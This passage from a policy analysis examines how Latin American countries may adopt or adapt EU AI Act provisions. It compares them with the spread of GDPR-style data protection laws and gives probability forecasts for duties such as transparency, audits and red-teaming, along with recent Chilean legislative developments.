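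Regulatory sandboxes give officials some direct experience with AI products. Colombia's Superintendence of Industry and Commerce opened one for privacy in AI projects in 2021, and the ANPD has a pilot on AI and data protection. Brazil's bill would let regulators suspend their own rules for participants and give small companies priority, but companies would remain liable for any harm. These sandboxes are better suited to studying transparency than to finding out whether a frontier model is dangerous.

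No Latin American government appears to have an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models. None was among the ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, and none is known to have joined since. Kenya was a founding member, so a country does not have to be rich or have a leading AI developer to take part.

Money is less of an obstacle in Brazil than elsewhere. Pomares reports that Brazil's four-year AI strategy has a budget of 4 billion US dollars, compared with 110 million over five years for Colombia's. She argues that countries cannot simply copy the European approach without the EU's "institutional density". Brazil could pay for an evaluation team with a small fraction of its AI budget, but standards bodies and experienced auditors take longer to develop.

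### Relying on foreign evaluations

Accepting tests done elsewhere would save the most money, and health regulation offers a good precedent. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, Anvisa and the regulators of Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States can all use the results of one audit of a manufacturer. Anvisa helps set the programme's rules and check the auditors, so it does not have to take foreign results on trust.

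AI has no equivalent programme, and European compliance documents would often be a poor substitute. Providers assess most high-risk systems themselves, so a regulator in Lima that accepted those assessments would be relying on the companies' own declarations. Reports on the most capable models are more useful, but the AI Office has to protect confidential information in them. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share such information with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality arrangements. Brazil or Chile could seek such an arrangement without copying the rest of the Act. They could also require developers to hand over the reports they send to Brussels, though a developer with no local business might refuse.

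A foreign test can also miss local risks. The product sold in Latin America may have different settings from the one tested, and a model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer it in Guaraní. An authority could accept the foreign results on general capabilities and spend its own money testing local languages and uses. It would still need a few people who can tell which foreign results apply.

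### Pooling experts and using public contracts

The Ibero-American Data Protection Network is the obvious place to share specialists. It published recommendations on AI and personal data in 2019, but Saverino and colleagues know of no official initiative, apart from the network's ChatGPT inquiry, that would show whether the recommendations had any effect. The network cannot order a company to do anything. Its members are data protection authorities, and Spain's new AI agency is a separate body, so some of the most relevant Spanish expertise may now lie outside the network.

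Pomares considers regional coordination the only realistic way for Latin America to gain a voice in AI governance, but she cites Mercosur's crisis as a sign of the difficulty. A shared testing team would need much less agreement than a common law. Suppose it had 20 specialists at 150,000 dollars each per year, or 3 million in total. Colombia's AI policy has a budget of about 22 million a year, so the team would take almost 14% of that if Colombia funded it by itself. If six countries shared the cost equally, each would pay half a million. Each country could keep its own powers to punish companies and use the team's findings as evidence.

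Governments could start supervising AI sooner through public procurement, because they do not need a new AI law to set conditions in their own contracts. A health ministry could require a supplier to provide test results, report failures within a fixed time and allow an independent audit. It could also withhold payment until the system passed tests on local patients' records. Chile's purchasing agency, ChileCompra, already has standard terms for data science and AI projects, which ministries can use instead of writing their own.

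A small municipality has much less bargaining power and may have to accept a global supplier's standard contract. Officials also need enough technical knowledge to reject a bad test report, particularly when the supplier is the only bidder. And contract terms bind only suppliers that sell to the state. If a private clinic bought the same diagnostic system without those terms, its patients would have no guarantee that anyone had tested it on people like them.

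## Which AI Act provisions are likely to be copied, adapted or ignored

Only a general law would protect both the private clinic's patients and the health ministry's. Such a law may or may not require anyone to test, audit or report on AI systems, but the data protection record gives some basis for an estimate. Several countries worked from the same European provisions and treated them differently, so the provisions they kept may have something in common.

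### Four features that should help a provision travel

Four features seem likely to help:

- The provision builds on a right that people in the country already have.
- Legislators can write it as a short general duty.
- It works without specialised institutions, such as standards bodies, testing laboratories or a large expert regulator.
- The people and companies it binds are within the country's reach because they live, trade or own property there.

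Legislators will probably copy a provision that has all four features, adapt one that has two or three, and ignore one that has one or none. They will probably also ignore any provision that conflicts with a local right, whatever its other features. This rule and the forecasts based on it are inferences from the data protection record.

### The rule against the data protection record

The table applies the rule to the GDPR elements that Carrillo and Jackson tracked, treating processors' duties and liability as one element.

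| GDPR provision | Builds on local rights | Short duty | No specialised institutions | Within reach | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach beyond the country's borders | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Adapted | Copied |
| Duties and liability of processors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Copied | Copied |
| Right to be forgotten | Conflicts | Yes | Yes | No | Dropped | Dropped |
| Data portability | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adapted | Copied |
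| Withdrawing consent as easily as giving it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Copied | Mostly dropped |
| Breach notice | No | Yes | No | Yes | Adapted | Adapted |
| Impact assessments | No | Yes | No | Yes | Adapted | Copied or adapted |
| Data protection officer | No | Yes | No | Yes | Adapted | Adapted |
| Heavier penalties | No | Yes | No | Yes | Adapted | Adapted |

The rule is right for six of the nine provisions. Guessing "adapted" every time would have been right for four, so the improvement is small. The test favors the rule, because the rule was drawn from the same record used to test it.

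The rule does explain some of the changes. A 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches is easy to write into law but of little use without an office ready to receive the reports, and most legislators left the deadline to a regulator. Heavier fines are generally practical, because most of the companies an authority fines are local. But to fine a multinational a share of its worldwide turnover, the authority must establish that turnover, defend the fine in court and perhaps collect money held abroad. This difficulty helps explain why the region's maximum fines stayed low.

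Latin American countries largely rejected the right to be forgotten because it conflicted with freedom of expression, but Chile's government proposed a limited version. Its message presenting the 2017 bill described the right to erasure as a way to guarantee a "so-called" right to be forgotten, but only for data about criminal, civil, administrative and disciplinary offences.

Data portability counts against the rule, since it was new to the region and spread anyway. Treating it as an extension of the old right of access would make the first test so loose that almost any new right could pass. Carrillo and Jackson note that until 2020 Uruguay was one of the few countries in the region where people could not keep their number when they changed phone company, and that it was the only one of the four countries studied to omit data portability. Elsewhere, people already knew the idea from their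 phone contracts, so familiarity may matter even when no legal right exists.

The rule also fails for the requirement that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. This requirement has all four features, yet only the Chilean bill came close to including it. Uruguayan legislators apparently saw no need to add to their existing consent rules. A new clause that fits closely with existing law can therefore look unnecessary.

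Rules with extraterritorial reach spread even though the companies they target are abroad. A legislature can easily claim authority over foreign companies, but regulators find that authority hard to use. The targets' location therefore probably affects enforcement more than it affects what legislators write.

Human review of automated decisions, which Carrillo and Jackson did not track, has all four features, but in Brazil the government's concern for start-ups and lenders outweighed them. Opposition from organised local businesses clearly matters, and the four features don't cover it. Adding it as a fifth would improve the score, but with only nine provisions, a rule with enough features could fit any result.

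### The rule against the AI texts

A second test uses the ratings of seven AI laws and bills, from Brazil, Chile (the bill as introduced), Peru, El Salvador, Colombia, Mexico and Argentina. The last row covers five duties (impact assessment, conformity assessment, outside audit, incident reporting and red-teaming) in Brazil's Senate text, the only one with enough published detail.

| AI Act provision | Features | Prediction | Correct | Correct if the guess is always "adapted" |
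|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | 4 | Copied | 1 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Risk classes | 2 | Adapted | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Individual rights | 4 | Copied | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Penalties | 2 | Adapted | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Five safety duties in Brazil | 1 or 2 | Adapted or dropped | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Total | | | 15 of 30 | 21 of 30 |

The rule is less accurate than guessing the same outcome for every provision. It goes wrong mainly because it predicts that popular provisions will be copied faithfully, when drafters usually rewrite them. Some of these changes made the provision stronger. Brazil's drafters, for example, gave people more rights than the AI Act does.

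A looser version of the rule would predict only whether a provision survives in some form. Provisions with four features survived in 10 of 13 cases and those with two features in 12 of 15, so having more than two made no visible difference. The two provisions with a single feature, conformity assessment and red-teaming, disappeared from the Brazilian text. That fits the rule, but two cases from one bill are weak evidence.

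El Salvador accounts for four of the eight dropped provisions. Its legislators chose a law to promote AI, so they did not weigh the European duties one by one. The kind of law a country chooses may therefore matter more than the features of any single provision.

### Chile changes course

Chile could become the next country to reject the entire European model. Its general AI bill was the region's closest copy of the AI Act. But in August 2026 the science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the bill "incongruente" (incoherent) and criticised its European emphasis on preventing risks and prohibiting uses, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). The government preferred the approach of the United States and Singapore, which it thought encouraged investment better. By October the minister was preparing a more flexible text with no risk categories, according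 to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026).

Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) describes technical, legal and fiscal objections to the replacement from the finance ministry, the president's advisers and the ministry that manages relations with Congress. The finance dispute was over a tax break that would let technology companies write off their investments at an accelerated rate of 100%.

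When the government's text did not arrive, the Senate's science committee unanimously approved the existing bill in general. According to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas*, the bill still follows the AI Act and would create a body to audit high-risk systems. The unanimous vote is weak evidence of support for that model, because the senators agreed only that Chile should legislate on AI.

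The government filed its replacement on 4 December. *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026) describes a framework law that allows people to develop and use AI without prior authorisation and leaves penalties to existing general and sector laws. The AI Act already lets most providers assess their own systems, so dropping its risk classes and separate fines would be a much larger departure than not requiring prior authorisation.

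*Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (Corvalán, 2026) reports that experts had already warned that the government would have to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. The Senate can still amend or reject the new text.

### A forecast for each provision

The forecast covers any Latin American country that passes a general AI law between now and the end of 2030, including the rules its government issues under that law by then. It assumes a 60% chance that such a law will be risk-based, with heavier duties for riskier systems, and a 40% chance that it will mainly promote or permit AI. Brazil's bill and Peru's regulation support the 60% figure. El Salvador's law and the Chilean government's new text are the main reasons it is not higher.

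The chance that a country drops a provision depends on whether its law is risk-based, which we assume has a 60% chance. For banned uses, a reasonable guess is that 5% of risk-based laws and 70% of the others would have no list of them. The overall chance is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 70% = 31%. The table rounds the results to the nearest five percentage points.

| AI Act provision | Copied | Adapted | Dropped | Dropped, risk-based laws only | What would change the estimate |
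|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | 20% | 50% | 30% | 5% | Chile's Senate keeps or removes the bans |
| Risk classes | 10% | 55% | 35% | 5% | Brazil passes its bill, or abandons it |
| Transparency | 40% | 40% | 20% | 5% | Deepfakes disrupt an election |
| Human review | 15% | 60% | 25% | 5% | Lenders win an exemption in Brazil |
| Impact assessment | 10% | 50% | 40% | 10% | Europe's template proves cheap to use |
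| Conformity assessment | 5% | 15% | 80% | 70% | The EU offers mutual recognition of tests |
| Outside audit | 5% | 40% | 55% | 35% | The region gains enough qualified auditors |
| Incident reporting | 10% | 45% | 45% | 15% | A serious AI incident occurs in the region |
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | 5% | 20% | 75% | 65% | Several countries fund a shared testing team |

These percentages are judgments. If 40% of the laws were risk-based, instead of the assumed 60%, the chance of dropping the bans would rise from about 31% to 44%.

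The transparency requirement is the most likely to be copied unchanged. Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot costs companies little, needs no technical standard and fits the habeas data tradition of letting people know what others do with their information. Even a law that mainly promotes AI could include it. Bans are also easy to write, and few local companies sell the banned products, but legislators tend to change the list of bans, as Brazil's senators did.

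Most risk-based laws outside the EU will probably include risk classes, but rarely in their European form, because other countries lack the EU's product laws and often prefer to let regulators update the list of risky uses.

A law that copied the AI Act on human review would require developers to build systems that people can understand, override and stop. Giving people a right to ask for a review afterwards would be an adaptation. The adaptation is more likely because data protection laws have made that right familiar, though a legislature may also decide that the existing right is enough. Brazil could also adopt the adaptation without a general AI law, through the consumer bill that TeleSíntese described.

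Impact assessments have a similar advantage, because officials in Uruguay or Ecuador could extend the form that companies already use for personal data. Legislators are likely to apply the requirement to fewer organisations, limit it to a fixed list of triggers or require an assessment only on request, all of which they have tried in data protection.

Conformity assessment is the least likely to be adopted, because it means little without technical standards and testing bodies, which a legislature cannot create just by passing a law. A few countries may accept European certificates or require tests for narrow uses such as medical devices.

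Latin American AI laws are much more likely to let regulators order outside audits than to require every high-risk system to pass an independent audit before release. Both the Brazilian text and Chile's original bill take roughly the first approach, which costs nothing until a regulator uses the power. Mandatory audits would immediately create demand for auditors the region does not have.

The 45% estimate that incident reporting will be adapted includes laws that set a reporting duty with no deadline, under which nobody would have to report anything until a regulator acted. The chance that a law passed by 2030 produces regular incident reports by then is probably closer to 25%.

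Even most risk-based laws will probably omit red-teaming, because the leading developers are abroad and few officials could judge the results. The 20% for adaptation mostly represents weaker duties, such as documenting whatever tests a developer chooses to run. Requiring developers to hand over the reports they send to Brussels would achieve more, but no government in the region is known to have proposed it.

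### Where experts disagree

No specialist writing about the region's AI laws gives a probability for each provision, but some of their views imply different numbers. The doubts about EU-style regulation on the 2025 panel reported by IAPP suggest a share of risk-based laws well below 60%. The panellist Javeria Sepulveda wanted to borrow risk classes and transparency, which are among the provisions with the best chances in the table, but she was recommending them rather than predicting their adoption.

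Saverino and colleagues are more confident about European influence. They consider the AI Act too complex and demanding to become a universal template, but still expect countries to adopt broad frameworks inspired by it. Some countries may add principles from the inter-American human rights system. Chile is one of their two main examples, but they wrote before its government turned against the European model. If the new text passes, their prediction will have failed there.

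Past forecasts also justify caution. Carrillo and Jackson misjudged whether bills would pass in Argentina and Costa Rica. The estimates above avoid part of that problem because they apply only to countries that pass a law, but they don't predict which countries will.

### Why the analogy may fail

The evidence covers only four countries scored against the GDPR and two general AI laws in force, so a single vote in Brazil would change the record considerably.

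Data protection law also had better-organised backing than the AI Act has. Carrillo and Jackson report that the Ibero-American Data Protection Network's agenda for 2015 to 2018 included promoting the European model, partly to help Spanish companies send data to Latin America. The AI Act offers no adequacy decision, and no comparable network is known to be promoting it to the region's legislatures. The data protection record is therefore too optimistic a guide to how the AI Act will spread, especially for duties that bring costs at home and little benefit in Europe.

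American opposition is stronger than it was when most countries passed their data protection laws, and the United States also offers a competing example. In September 2026, Lincolao and a Chilean delegation took the debate on the AI bill to Washington and visited NASA and the White House, according to *Con visitas a la NASA y a la Casa Blanca* (Corvalán, 2026). The trip shows that her government was looking to the United States for ideas, but not that American officials shaped the new text, since the minister had already rejected the European approach by August.

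The EU has weakened its example by delaying the high-risk rules. The delay could reduce copying at first and increase it later, because a legislature that votes before December 2027 would have to copy untested duties, while one that votes in 2029 could use finished standards and learn from up to two years of practice.

AI is also changing faster than the uses of personal data did. An AI bill that took as long as Chile's data protection reform would reach a final vote with definitions written for very different systems. This gives legislators more reason to choose general duties and lists that regulators can update, and less reason to adopt a fixed compute threshold. Some governments may also wait, because a detailed law could be out of date before it took effect.

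Serious incidents could make legislators more likely to require incident reporting. Brazil passed its data protection law five months after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018, although the bill was much older and the timing does not prove a connection. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 gave legislators a reason to ask for incident reports and tests of advanced models. After a comparable incident at a Latin American bank or power company, the estimated chance that a new law includes incident reporting should rise from 55% to perhaps 70%.

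So far the break-in has had little visible effect on legislation in the region. Less than five months after it, Chile's government filed a text meant to free AI development from prior authorisation. The break-in happened abroad and harmed no Chileans, so legislators in Chile may have seen it as a problem for the United States or the EU to solve.
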